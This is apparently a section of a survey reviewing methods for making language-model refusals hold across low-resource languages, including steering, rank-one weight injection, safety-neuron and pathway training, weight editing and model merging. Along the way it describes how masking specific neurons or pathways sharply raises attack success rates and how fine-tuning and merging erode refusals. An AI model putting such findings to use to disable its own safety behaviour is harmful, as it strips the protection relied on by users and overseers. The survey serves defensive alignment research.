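Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in Wang and colleagues' study. In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Anastasiia Ivanova repeated their experiments on Qwen2.5-14B with three more: Belarusian, which is closely related to Russian; Bashkir, a Turkic language spoken mainly in Russia; and Tajik, which is close to Persian but written in Cyrillic. The table gives compliance rates for harmful prompts, in percent, and silhouette scores, which measure the separation between harmful and harmless prompts.

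| Language | Compliance before steering | After adding the English direction | Silhouette score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belarusian | 24.7 | 1 | 0.169 |
| Bashkir | 87.9 | 41 | 0.046 |
| Tajik | 92.0 | 43 | 0.065 |

English had a compliance rate of 4.9% and a silhouette score of 0.356, while Yoruba had 61.5% and 0.085. In this model, unlike in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the less safe languages were also the ones with poor separation.

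Ivanova concludes that universality is a matter of degree. The Belarusian direction affected refusal in English almost as strongly as the English direction did, although the model complied with a quarter of harmful Belarusian requests. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions did not work reliably in any language, including their own, is a little too strong for Tajik. The Tajik direction produced about 0.6 of the largest possible change in Belarusian and 0.3 in English, compared with roughly 0.25 and 0.01 for the Bashkir direction.

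Wang and colleagues' method may itself weaken such directions. It discards harmful prompts that the model is unlikely to refuse, so few are left to average in a language where the model answers about 90% of harmful prompts. The average difference may then reflect topic or wording more than refusal.

The similarity between refusal directions also did not fully predict the effect of steering. At layer 30, where the English direction was strongest, the Bashkir direction was almost perpendicular to it (cosine similarity of about −0.01). Adding the English direction still more than halved compliance in Bashkir, probably because later layers respond to it by refusing, whether or not a Bashkir prompt would have produced that signal by itself. The Bashkir direction was most similar to the English one at about layers 35 to 40, and the Tajik direction at about layers 20 to 25, so a comparison at one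 fixed layer can miss a signal at other layers.

These findings come from one model and machine-translated prompts. Ivanova checked the translations using her knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and says the check was least reliable for Bashkir. Poor translation could lower both the separation and the refusal rate. The steering test again used only harmful prompts, so it doesn't show how many harmless Bashkir requests the steered model would refuse.

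Results in African languages look more favorable. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring for Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) reports that steering with English hidden states alone restored safety in Igala, Igbo, Hausa and Yoruba on four models with 7B to 70B parameters, while MMLU accuracy fell by less than 0.35 points. The paper also proposes predicting when steering will fail from the rate measured before steering. Below 15%, a ceiling effect leaves little to gain, and above 60%, steering has the opposite of the intended effect. This rule would exclude Bashkir and Tajik, where Ivanova found a large benefit, so the cutoffs may not apply to other models.

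### Writing the direction into the weights

Steering requires access to the hidden states every time the model runs. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, make the change permanent with Rank-One Safety Injection (ROSI). They compute the direction from 50 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts, then modify every matrix $W$ whose output the model adds to its hidden states:

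$$W' = W + \alpha\,\hat r\,\bar w^{\top}$$

Here $\bar w$ is the average of the rows of $W$. The added matrix has rank 1, because each of its columns is a multiple of $\hat r$. For an input $u$, the new output is

$$W'u = Wu + \alpha\,(\bar w\cdot u)\,\hat r$$

The number $\bar w\cdot u$ equals the average of the entries of $Wu$. If the original output were $(0.5, -0.1, 0.2)$, the average would be 0.2 and ROSI would add $0.2\alpha$ along the refusal direction. The push varies with the input, and it points away from refusal if the average is negative. The formula therefore does not guarantee the small, consistent push that the paper describes, and the case for ROSI depends on its results.

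In English, ROSI raised the refusal rate for harmful requests in all nine aligned models, by 0.2 to 18.2 percentage points. Compliance with 512 ordinary Alpaca instructions stayed above 95% in eight of the models and fell from 98.6% to 91.4% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Abu Shairah and colleagues also tested transfer between English and Arabic on three models, using Gemma-3-27B to translate the prompts. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests refused.

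| Model | Test language | Without ROSI | English direction | Arabic direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | English | 79.5 | 92.7 | 92.0 |
| | Arabic | 71.8 | 86.7 | 84.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | English | 95.8 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| | Arabic | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Yi-6B | English | 81.3 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| | Arabic | 34.6 | 77.8 | 50.9 |

Yi-6B is the most informative case because it started with a large safety gap. The English direction more than doubled its refusal rate in Arabic and worked much better there than the Arabic direction did. Yet the Arabic direction raised refusal in English to 100%, so it did carry a refusal signal. As with Belarusian in Ivanova's experiment, a direction from a language with partial safety alignment transferred well.

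The researchers report no compliance rates for harmless Arabic prompts, so Yi-6B may have become more likely to refuse Arabic requests in general. They also did not test low-resource languages such as Bashkir or Yoruba, which have far less text available than Arabic.

Another of their experiments suggests a way to get a better direction when a model seldom refuses. The Dolphin models are open models that Dolphin's developers further trained to ignore safety. On the Qwen2.5-3B version, ROSI with an ordinary direction lowered the refusal rate for harmful requests from 50.0% to 33.6%. The researchers also computed a direction while the model's prompt included an instruction to refuse harmful requests. ROSI with this direction raised the rate from 50.0% to 86.0%, even though they removed the instruction before testing. The instruction had made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate.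 The same step might improve directions from languages such as Bashkir, but these experiments were in English.

ROSI may also help developers who adapt an aligned model to a new language, since fine-tuning can weaken refusals. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-chat on a general English instruction dataset reduced its refusal rate from 99.8% to 82.7%. Applying ROSI before fine-tuning left the rate at 98.6%, but applying it afterwards raised the rate only to 85.5%.

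### A weak result in the tests of MSD

Steering did badly as a baseline in *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, the paper that introduced MSD. Qin and colleagues call the baseline PolyRefuse, after Wang and colleagues' dataset. The table shows the baseline's average ASR on MultiJail across ten languages and its accuracy on the MMMLU knowledge test, both in percent.

| Model | ASR, original | ASR, steered | MMMLU, original | MMMLU, steered |
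|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 22.03 | 21.46 | 32.05 | 31.20 |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.21 | 22.35 | 48.17 | 44.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 20.26 | 20.45 | 58.26 | 57.90 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 21.68 | 23.53 | 64.65 | 64.61 |

Qin and colleagues attribute the weakness of such training-free methods to poor generalization across datasets. Wang and colleagues' harmful prompts come partly from AdvBench, so a refusal direction computed from them may work less well on MultiJail. But the difference in datasets probably doesn't fully explain the weak results. Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B. Wang and colleagues reduced its compliance to near zero in most languages, while in the MSD paper steering lowered its ASR only from 7.30% to 6.67% in English and from 9.52% to 8.57% in Arabic.

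Steering that was too weak or applied at an unsuitable layer would produce such small changes. Qin and colleagues write that they followed the original implementation and settings, but do not give the layer or strength. Steering did affect Llama-3-8B, lowering its MMMLU accuracy by 4 points. For that model, the problem may have been the direction or layer, since stronger steering of the same kind could have done more damage without producing more refusals.

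Scoring also affects the results, because the ASR counts invalid answers as successful attacks. Steering toward refusal can't improve a model's command of a language, and it may make a coherent answer incoherent. On Qwen-2.5-7B, the ASR in Swahili was 99.05% both with and without steering. On Qwen-3-8B, about half of the increase in the average ASR came from Javanese, where the ASR rose from 19.68% to 28.89%. Qin and colleagues do not separate harmful steered answers from invalid ones, so the increase could reflect more of either.

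## Updating only the neurons and pathways that languages share

Rank-One Safety Injection makes a small change to every matrix that adds to the hidden states, while other methods first locate the small part of a model responsible for safe behavior and change only the weights there. If English and other languages share that part, strengthening it should make the model safer in all of them without disturbing its other abilities. In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained about 0.5% of Llama-3.1-8B's weights and cut its average attack success rate on MultiJail from 31.47% to 2.22%. Training the same number of randomly chosen neurons on the same data cut the rate to 13.06%. Much of the improvement therefore did not depend on which neurons they chose.

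### Locating safety in the network

Besides an MLP, each layer of a language model has an attention block, which lets a token's hidden state take in information from earlier tokens. Its weights form four matrices, called query, key, value and output. Zhang and colleagues treat a single row or column of one of these matrices as a neuron. To measure how much neuron $N$ matters for an input $x$, they switch it off and record how far the model's output vector $f(x)$ moves:

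$$\Delta(x, N) = \lVert f(x) - f_{N}(x)\rVert_2$$

They average this over two sets of texts in each language: 802 harmful prompts with refusals, and 1,000 ordinary prompts with normal answers. In each layer, a neuron counts as a safety neuron for language $t$ if it is in the top 3% for the harmful set but not for the ordinary set. The shared neurons are those that are also safety neurons for English:

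$$S_t = \text{Top}_{3\%}(\text{harmful}) \setminus \text{Top}_{3\%}(\text{ordinary}) \qquad S_t^{\text{shared}} = S_t \cap S_{\text{en}}$$

The subtraction removes most of the candidates, because the two lists overlap by 91 to 95%. The neurons on both lists presumably handle grammar, vocabulary and other things that every prompt requires.

*Who Bridges Safety?* selects safety neurons in the MLP blocks with a similar subtraction, then looks for pathways between them. A pathway links a safety neuron in one layer to a safety neuron in the next. The researchers keep a pathway if it passes either of two tests.

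One test uses the phi coefficient, a correlation between two on/off values, to measure whether the two neurons tend to be active together. If each neuron is active on half of the prompts, independently of the other, both are active on a quarter of them and the coefficient is 0. If they are always active on the same prompts, it is 1. The correlation must be stronger on harmful prompts than on harmless ones.

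In the other test, the researchers replace the first neuron's activation on harmful prompts with its average on harmless ones and measure how much the second neuron changes. The change has to be at least two standard deviations larger than the average effect of doing the same to randomly chosen non-safety neurons. Unlike a list of neurons that each matter individually, a pathway therefore provides evidence that the neurons affect one another.

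### What masking shows

Both groups tested their selections by masking them, either disabling the neurons or fixing their activations at a neutral value. The table shows how many percentage points this added to ASR on MultiJail, alongside the increase from masking a random selection of the same size.

| Model | Masked part | Increase | Increase with random masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Safety neurons | 32.56 | 2.68 |
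| | Shared neurons | 11.85 | 0.95 |
| | Safety pathways | 33.49 | 1.21 |
| | Shared pathways | 35.15 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Safety neurons | 36.01 | 2.81 |
| | Shared neurons | 5.66 | 1.38 |
| | Safety pathways | 17.24 | −2.76 |
| | Shared pathways | 9.75 | −2.79 |

Refusal clearly depends on the selected parts, since removing random ones does little. The evidence about sharing is less clear. Masking the neurons that other languages share with English had about a third of the effect of masking all safety neurons on Qwen, and a sixth on Llama. Much of the refusal behavior in these languages therefore seems to depend on neurons outside the English set, although Zhang and colleagues write that these languages rely strictly on the shared ones. The pathway results fit their claim better. On Qwen, masking the shared pathways did slightly more damage than masking the full set that contains them,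 perhaps because the larger intervention broke some answers so badly that they no longer counted as harmful.

*One Anchor for All* (2026) gives stronger evidence that languages share safety neurons, in models that process images as well as text. Masking the shared safety neurons raised the attack success rate (ASR) substantially in all ten languages, while masking safety neurons specific to one language hardly changed it.

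However, a random mask is a weak control. Most neurons have little effect on any given output, so a set chosen for its large effects will do more damage than a random one, whatever its function. *Who Bridges Safety?* includes a stricter comparison on Qwen3-8B, which masks safety neurons that belong to no pathway but match the pathway neurons in number, importance and activation on harmful prompts. This raised the ASR by 9.3 points on AdvBench-X and hardly at all on MultiJail, while masking the pathway neurons raised it by 61.1 and 36.4 points. The connections therefore provide information that the importance scores alone do not provide.

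To show that a component is specific to safety, researchers also have to check what else fails when it is masked. In *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026), masking the safety neurons reduced general ability about as little as masking random neurons from the same layers, but reduced safety far more. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor *Who Bridges Safety?* reports general ability after masking, so the neurons they identify might also serve other purposes, such as following instructions.

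Masking also can't show that a component is enough to produce a refusal. State transfer is better suited to testing this, and *Safety Kernel* (2026) combines it with suppression of a small set of shared neurons.

### Training only the English part

For training, both groups translate harmful English prompts and their refusals into the target languages. They then run SFT on all the languages together, but with a mask $m$ that is 1 for weights in the English safety neurons or pathways and 0 for all others:

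$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}\big)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size and $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, so weights outside the English part never change.

Both groups attribute the transfer to the neurons or pathways that English shares with other languages, but they update all the English ones. Zhang and colleagues do this because they want prompts in other languages to activate more of the English neurons, which would enlarge the overlap. *Who Bridges Safety?* recommends training the shared pathways together with the full English refusal mechanism, because the shared pathways are sparse and don't contain all of it.

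The paper's own mathematical analysis does not support this choice. It estimates how one small update changes the target-language loss $\mathcal{L}_t$:

$$\Delta\mathcal{L}_t \approx -\eta\left(\langle g_t, g_{\text{en}}\rangle + \alpha\lVert g_t\rVert^2\right)$$

The vectors $g_t$ and $g_{\text{en}}$ are the gradients of the two languages' safety losses on the shared weights, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the target-language data. The first term lowers the loss if the English and target-language gradients agree. The second comes from the translated examples and always lowers it. Weights that belong only to the English pathways drop out because the analysis assumes they barely affect the target language, so updating only the shared weights should work just as well for a single step. Over many steps, other languages may start to use more of the English pathways, and the researchers found more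 of them in use after training. But neither paper reports a run that updates only the shared weights.

The next table shows the average ASR on MultiJail, in percent. The English neurons made up 0.51 to 0.57% of the weights and the English pathways 0.46 to 0.71%.

| Method | Model | Untrained | Random part | English part | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | Gemma-2-9B | 10.93 | 5.12 | 1.59 | 8.84 |
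| | Qwen3-8B | 19.86 | 19.46 | 8.75 | 9.25 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.47 | 13.06 | 2.22 | 3.76 |
| Pathways | Gemma-2-9B | 10.93 | 9.61 | 2.54 | 8.70 |
| | Qwen3-8B | 28.11 | 26.94 | 8.29 | 24.48 |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.91 | 8.96 | 4.97 | 8.89 |

Updating the shared neurons or pathways always helped more than updating random ones, but the size of the advantage varied widely. On Llama, random neurons gave 63% of the improvement that shared neurons did, and random pathways gave 85% of the improvement from shared pathways. On Qwen, random neurons and pathways gave almost no improvement. Zhang and colleagues call the effect of random neurons marginal, but this is true only of Qwen.

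The rates reported for the untrained models in the pathway experiments are doubtful. *Who Bridges Safety?* lists twelve languages for these experiments, but Llama's untrained rates on both benchmarks are identical to the six-language averages in Zhao and colleagues' MPO study, and Gemma's are identical to the seven-language averages in *Who Transfers Safety?*. Comparisons between the trained versions are more reliable.

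It's also unclear which neurons Zhang and colleagues trained. The two English lists overlap by about 95%, so the subtraction should leave roughly 0.15% of the attention neurons. Attention accounts for about a sixth of Llama's weights, so this is around 0.03% of the model, but the paper reports training 0.51%. That is close to the share that the entire top 3% of attention neurons would make up. If the mask covered that whole list, most of the trained neurons also mattered for ordinary prompts.

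Training pathways worked only slightly better than training neurons. *Who Bridges Safety?* compares the two on MultiJail in English, Chinese, Korean, Bengali and Swahili. On Gemma, the average attack success rate was 2.29% with pathways and 3.30% with Zhang and colleagues' neurons. On Llama, it was 4.58% with pathways and 5.27% with neurons. The differences are about 16 answers out of 1,575 on Gemma and 11 on Llama.

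Both methods largely preserved general ability. With the neuron method, accuracy on multilingual math rose from 54.65% to 55.51% for Gemma and from 55.11% to 56.43% for Qwen. Training all of Gemma's weights on the same data cut its math accuracy to 23.86%. With the pathway method, Llama's score on the MMMLU knowledge test fell from 51.85% to 51.40%.

*Who Bridges Safety?* also tested over-refusal with XSTest, a set of harmless English prompts that sound dangerous. After training, the refusal rate fell from 6.4% to 4.0% on Llama but rose from 1.6% to 5.6% on Qwen, the model on which the choice of pathways mattered most. Nobody has run the same test on these models in Bengali or Swahili.

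Both groups tested held-out languages by leaving one language at a time out of the training data. Zhang and colleagues' test is harder because Llama started out unsafe in several of these languages. In Bengali, the ASR fell from at least 65% to 12.8% on AdvBench-X and 15.23% on MultiJail. (The paper seems to have swapped the untrained rates for the two benchmarks.) Finding the English neurons requires no Bengali text, so Bengali was absent from both the neuron search and the training. When the training data included Bengali, the MultiJail rate was 6.03%. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, Gemma's average MultiJail ASR over five held-out languages fell from 10.10% to 3.87%.

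Safety training on English data alone did not transfer consistently. When Zhang and colleagues trained the English neurons only on English examples, Llama's average attack success rate on MultiJail fell to 10.98%, but Gemma's rose from 10.93% to 23.49%. In *Who Bridges Safety?*, training the pathways only on English data lowered Gemma's average rate from 12.32% to 3.87%.

The low-resource figures also depend on scores from GPT-4o, which judged the answers in both studies and whose reliability in these languages is uncertain. *Who Bridges Safety?* compared GPT-4o's labels with those of Llama-Guard-3, a safety classifier from Meta, and found that the two agreed on 97% of answers in English but only 65 to 67% in Swahili, Nepali and Bengali.

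### Computing the change with a formula

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* (Liang, Wang and Wang, 2026) uses no gradient training. It selects MLP neurons that are more active on harmful prompts than on harmless ones. The difference must be large compared with either that of other neurons in the layer or the neuron's own variation between prompts. The selected neurons respond to harmful prompts but may not influence refusal. Because the harmless prompts were reasoning questions, some of these neurons may respond to topic rather than harmfulness.

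Amplifying the English safety neurons made several small models safer in other languages, but unevenly. Low-resource languages shared fewer safety neurons with English, and Liang and colleagues argue that amplification strengthens the wrong pattern in these languages. Their method, Sparse Weight Editing, instead changes the weights so that harmful prompts in the target language produce the English pattern.

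Suppose the rows of $X_t$ are the features that enter a layer for harmful target-language prompts, and those of $X_s$ are the features for harmless prompts. $W$ contains the weights leading into the safety neurons, and $Y$ the activations that English versions of the harmful prompts produce there. The gap to close is $D = Y - X_tW$. The method looks for a change $\Delta$ to $W$ that solves

$$\min_{\Delta}\ \lVert X_t\Delta - D\rVert_F^2 + \gamma\lVert X_s\Delta\rVert_F^2 + \lambda\lVert\Delta\rVert_F^2 \qquad \text{with } \operatorname{rank}(\Delta)\le r$$

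The first term moves the harmful prompts toward the English pattern. The second penalizes any effect on harmless prompts, and the third keeps the change small. The rank limit restricts the change to at most $r$ directions, so it can't fit the noise in a small number of examples.

With one feature and one neuron, the solution is $\Delta = x_tD/(x_t^2+\gamma x_s^2+\lambda)$. If $x_t = 2$, $x_s = 1$, $D = 1$ and both penalties are zero, $\Delta$ is 0.5. This closes the gap completely but shifts the harmless prompt by 0.5. Raising $\gamma$ to 4 halves $\Delta$, so the edit closes half of the gap and shifts the harmless prompt by 0.25. With thousands of features, harmful and harmless prompts can differ in direction, which usually makes the trade-off less severe.

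In the general case, define

$$Q = X_t^\top X_t + \gamma X_s^\top X_s + \lambda I \qquad M = Q^{-1}X_t^\top D$$

Without the rank limit, $M$ is the best change. To impose the limit, one factors $Q$ into $R^\top R$, keeps only the $r$ largest singular values of $RM$, and multiplies the result by $R^{-1}$. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the resulting matrix minimizes the objective exactly. The objective is an approximation because it leaves out the nonlinear function that the MLP applies to its inputs.

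Liang and colleagues tested seven models with 0.5B to 7B parameters. They machine-translated 313 harmful English prompts into seven languages and had a classifier, Qwen3Guard, judge the answers. These are the ASRs for four of the models, in percent, calculated from the paper's counts over all eight languages:

| Model | Before | Edited | MPO | MPO and edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.3 | 17.5 | 19.5 | 13.0 |
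| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.7 | 6.5 | 9.3 | 5.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 25.7 | 8.9 | 7.5 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.3 | 5.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

The edit beat MPO on both Llama models but on none of the five Qwen models. Combining the edit with MPO worked best on all seven models. Bengali remained the least safe language. Llama-3.2-1B still gave unsafe answers to 144 of 313 Bengali prompts, down from 179. In Hebrew, both Llama models became slightly less safe. General ability mostly changed little, though Qwen2.5-3B lost 2.3 points on multilingual MMLU.

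The paper describes these tests as zero-shot, but only the prompts were new, since all eight languages contributed examples to the edit. When Liang and colleagues replaced their safety neurons with a set chosen by another method, the ASR on Llama-3.2-1B fell from 17.53% to 14.93%. The edit therefore does not depend on their particular selection, but they did not test a random set of neurons, so one can't tell how much it depends on selecting safety neurons at all.

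The method also assumes that safety can be edited without affecting how the model represents the language of a prompt. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) found that this holds only in models where safety and language identity are weakly entangled. In other models, editing safety-related weights damages language identity. Liang and colleagues do not report whether their edited models still answered in the prompt's language.

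### Heads that matter for a language

*Soteria* (Banerjee, Layek and colleagues, 2025) selects components by their role in a language instead of their role in safety. An attention block consists of several heads, which work in parallel and have separate weights. The researchers rank the heads using five ordinary tasks, such as naming a country's capital or a word's antonym, translated into each language. Each prompt contains a few solved examples and a new question. The researchers scramble the answers in the examples, which makes the model less likely to answer the new question correctly, then replace one head's output with its average on unscrambled prompts. The more this raises the probability of the correct answer, the higher the head ranks.

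The information about safety comes from a second model. Banerjee and colleagues fine-tune a copy on harmful questions with harmful answers and subtract the original weights from the result. This difference, a kind of task vector, points toward harmful behavior. They keep only the entries $H$ that belong to the output weights of the selected heads and subtract them from the original model:

$$\theta' = \theta - \lambda H$$

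The edit changes about 3% of the weights, in roughly half of all heads. A variant, SoteriaU, uses a single set of heads that rank highly in at least 75% of the languages, so it comes closest to the idea of a shared component. Banerjee and colleagues tested it on MultiJail in 12 languages. The table gives average ASRs in percent, calculated from the paper's results for five high-resource languages (English, Chinese, Spanish, French and German) and three it classes as low-resource (Bengali, Tamil and Telugu).

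| Model | High-resource, before | After | Low-resource, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.6 | 19.0 | 38.7 | 23.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 22.8 | 11.2 | 30.3 | 24.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 29.6 | 16.0 | 11.7 | 2.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20.4 | 4.4 | 21.7 | 19.3 |

On all four models, the attack success rate (ASR) fell by more points in the high-resource languages. On Phi, two language groups that started with about the same ASR ended up 15 points apart. On XThreatBench, the researchers' own set of harmful prompts, Phi's ASR rose in five of the 12 languages, including from 5% to 16% in Thai.

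One reason may be that the languages share fewer heads than the method assumes. In Llama, the most important heads for high- and medium-resource languages were mostly in layers 12 to 20, while those for low-resource languages were in layers 28 to 31. A vote across 12 languages, only three of them low-resource, will tend to favor the middle layers.

Soteria changed scores on MMLU and TruthfulQA, both English tests, by at most 0.1 points. Banerjee and colleagues did not measure general ability in other languages or refusals of harmless requests, and they tested only languages they had also used to select the heads. They also report no control that edits random heads. The closest is a baseline that subtracts the largest 3% of the harmful difference, wherever those weights are in the model. On Llama, this baseline left the attack success rate on MultiJail at about 30 to 35% in high-resource languages,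 compared with 15 to 20% for the original, language-specific Soteria. Restricting the edit to attention heads therefore seems to help, but showing that the ranking of heads also helps would require a comparison with random heads.

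## Merging models and swapping layers

Soteria subtracts part of a task vector from a model's weights. Developers can also add task vectors together to combine one model's refusals with another's language ability, without training on both kinds of data. In *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, Shin and Hwang (2026) merged an English safety expert (a model fine-tuned on English safety examples) with experts in four other languages. On Llama-3.1-8B, merging cut the average share of unsafe answers on MultiJail from 37.8% for the language experts to 18.7%. The English safety expert alone scored 16.0%, so merging is worthwhile only if the language expert adds enough ability to make up for the higher share of unsafe answers.

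### Adding task vectors

The simplest merge adds both task vectors to the base model, each multiplied by a chosen strength:

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + a\,(\theta_{\text{safe}} - \theta_{\text{base}}) + b\,(\theta_{\text{lang}} - \theta_{\text{base}})$$

If $a$ and $b$ add up to 1, the base cancels out and the result is a weighted average of the two experts. Suppose a model has only three weights. Both experts changed the first in the same direction, only the safety expert changed the second, and the two experts changed the third in opposite directions. The table shows how far each merge moves the weights from the base.

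| | Agreement | Independence | Conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety vector | +0.4 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Language vector | +0.2 | 0 | −0.3 |
| Sum ($a = b = 1$) | +0.6 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Average ($a = b = 0.5$) | +0.3 | +0.3 | +0.1 |
| TIES | +0.3 | +0.6 | +0.5 |

The sum keeps the independent change in full but moves the first weight further than either expert did. The average avoids this overshoot but halves the independent change. For the weight where the experts conflict, both methods keep less than half of the safety expert's change and move the weight in the opposite direction from the language expert.

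TIES, a merging method from 2023, resolves conflicts between changes to the same weight. It first discards the smallest changes. For each weight, it then picks the direction with the larger total and averages only the changes in that direction. In the example, TIES keeps the safety expert's change and discards the language expert's. In *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026) used TIES to combine a language vector, learned from plain text, with a task vector learned from English examples. The combination improved summaries in three of four African languages, but they did not test safety.

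The safety experiments also use two other methods, DARE and SLERP. DARE randomly sets some of the weight changes to zero and enlarges the rest to compensate, so the vectors overlap less. SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line, which preserves the length of the weight vectors. When two models share a base, the angle between them is usually so small that the arc and the line nearly coincide.

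### Restoring safety after a model learns a new language

Merging could help because adapting a model to a language often weakens its refusals. *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that training on harmless data in various languages reduced safety by very different amounts, and that these reductions had little relation to changes in general ability. Some models still refused in English but complied more often in other languages, so an English safety test would have missed the problem.

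*Chat Vector* (2023) was an early use of task vectors for new languages. It continued Llama 2's pretraining on text in a target language, then added the difference in weights between Meta's chat model and the base model. This can give the adapted model conversational behavior without any instruction data in the target language. The paper also measured the toxicity of text generated in Chinese. However, the chat vector contains everything Meta's alignment training changed, so safety can't be strengthened separately from helpfulness.

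Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, isolated safety with a method called RESTA. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on 100 harmful questions with helpful answers, then subtracted this unsafe copy from the original. The result is a safety vector $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, the reverse of the harmful vector in Soteria. If ordinary fine-tuning adds a useful change $\delta_{\text{task}}$ but also removes an amount $\lambda$ of safety, adding the vector back with strength $\gamma$ gives

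$$\theta = \theta_{\text{aligned}} + \delta_{\text{task}} - (\lambda - \gamma)\,\delta_{\text{safe}}$$

Safety is fully restored when $\gamma = \lambda$. But $\lambda$ can't be observed, and the researchers used $\gamma = 0.5$ throughout.

They applied the same vector to models fine-tuned on code, math, or instructions in Chinese, Hindi or English. On CatQA, their own set of 550 harmful questions, the average rate of harmful answers in English fell from 22.2% to 4.3% when fine-tuning had updated all the weights. They reported reductions of 24.5% in Chinese and 21.4% in Vietnamese, which appear to be percentage points. None of the fine-tuning sets was in Vietnamese, so an English safety vector can affect a language absent from the fine-tuning data.

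The CatQA figures may be too favorable because the 100 questions used to make the unsafe copy came from CatQA. On three other benchmarks, the harmful rate fell from 9.2% to 1.6%. Liang and colleagues object that RESTA requires developers to deliberately create an unsafe model, and that the vector depends on which harms the questions cover.

The original chat model can also be the source of safety. *Adapting Chat Language Models Using Only Target Unlabeled Language Data* (Yamaguchi, Morishita and colleagues, 2024) presents ElChat, a method that trains a chat model on plain text in a new language and then merges it with its original version. ElChat also copies back the original weights for the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The researchers tested the method in seven languages, including Amharic, Burmese and Telugu, on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

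ElChat followed English instructions 13 to 14 points more accurately than the adapted model without these repairs. On safety tests in the target languages, it scored higher than the chat vector on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model avoids common falsehoods. It often scored lower, by up to 6 points, on ToxiGen and ImplicitHate, which test whether a model assigns higher probability to harmless sentences than to hateful ones. The original chat model scored lowest on these two tests in the target languages, and merging it back in lowered the adapted model's scores. A merge therefore adds the donor model's behavior in Burmese as well as in English. None of the three tests measures refusal of harmful requests.

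Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues (2026), in *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models*, describe a recent practical case. Their team at the telecommunications company Orange fine-tuned Qwen3 models on Wolof, a language with 23 million speakers, mostly in Senegal. They then applied DPO with about 234,000 general preference pairs, some of them about safety. About 98% of the pairs were in English and none were in Wolof. One of their merges averages the original model, the Wolof model and the model after DPO. If $L$ is the change from Wolof training and $P$ the further change from DPO, the average is

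$$\tfrac13\theta + \tfrac13(\theta + L) + \tfrac13(\theta + L + P) = \theta + \tfrac23 L + \tfrac13 P$$

The merge thus keeps two-thirds of the Wolof training but only a third of the preference training. Orange is trying the models in customer service, but all four of the paper's safety tests are in English, so they don't measure how the models respond to harmful requests in Wolof.

### Merging compared with mixing the data

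A developer who has safety data and general data can train one model on both, or train a separate model on each and merge the two. *Mix Data or Merge Models?* (Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues, 2024) compares these options on Aya 23, an 8B multilingual model from Cohere that had not been optimized for safety. Both kinds of data covered English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. The table shows the percentage reduction in harmful answers relative to the original model and the percentage win rate against it on general prompts. GPT-4 judged both.

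| Training | SFT, harm reduction | SFT, win rate | DPO, harm reduction | DPO, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General data only | 41.4 | 70.0 | 39.2 | 70.7 |
| Safety data only | 64.4 | 64.8 | 68.2 | 75.0 |
| Both, mixed | 56.6 | 67.4 | 54.7 | 71.0 |
| Linear merge | 49.1 | 76.0 | 48.6 | 75.0 |
| SLERP | 58.2 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 78.0 |
| TIES | 45.2 | 74.9 | 65.1 | 63.6 |
| DARE with TIES | 56.1 | 70.0 | 55.9 | 78.5 |

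Merging beat mixing on general prompts in seven of eight cases, but on safety in only four. The paper highlights the 10-point safety advantage of TIES with DPO, but the model trained with DPO on safety data alone was even safer and had a much higher win rate. SLERP was the only merging method that beat mixing on both safety and general prompts with both training methods, and its safety advantage was 2 to 3 points.

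SLERP's advantage over the linear merge may come from varying the proportions of the two models by layer rather than from interpolating along an arc. The researchers let the proportions vary with depth for every method except the linear merge, so early layers could come mostly from one model and late layers mostly from the other, which is close to layer swapping. Yamaguchi and colleagues used one proportion throughout and found that SLERP and linear merging gave similar results.

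Aakanksha and colleagues also trained a separate model for each language on both safety and general data. Merging these models reduced harmful answers by up to 6.6 points more than training one model on all the languages. Developers can therefore train for each language separately, but they still need safety data in every language.

According to *AlignMerge* (2025), earlier work by Hammoud and colleagues found that popular merging methods could produce highly misaligned models even when each component was safe. Developers therefore have to test the merged model rather than rely on safety results for its components.

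### How layer swapping began

Layer swapping combines two fine-tuned models, or experts, by taking each layer whole from one or the other instead of mixing their weights. Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models* to transfer math ability, not safety. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on English math problems and, separately, on general instructions in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali or Japanese, using 30,000 to 40,000 examples for each expert.

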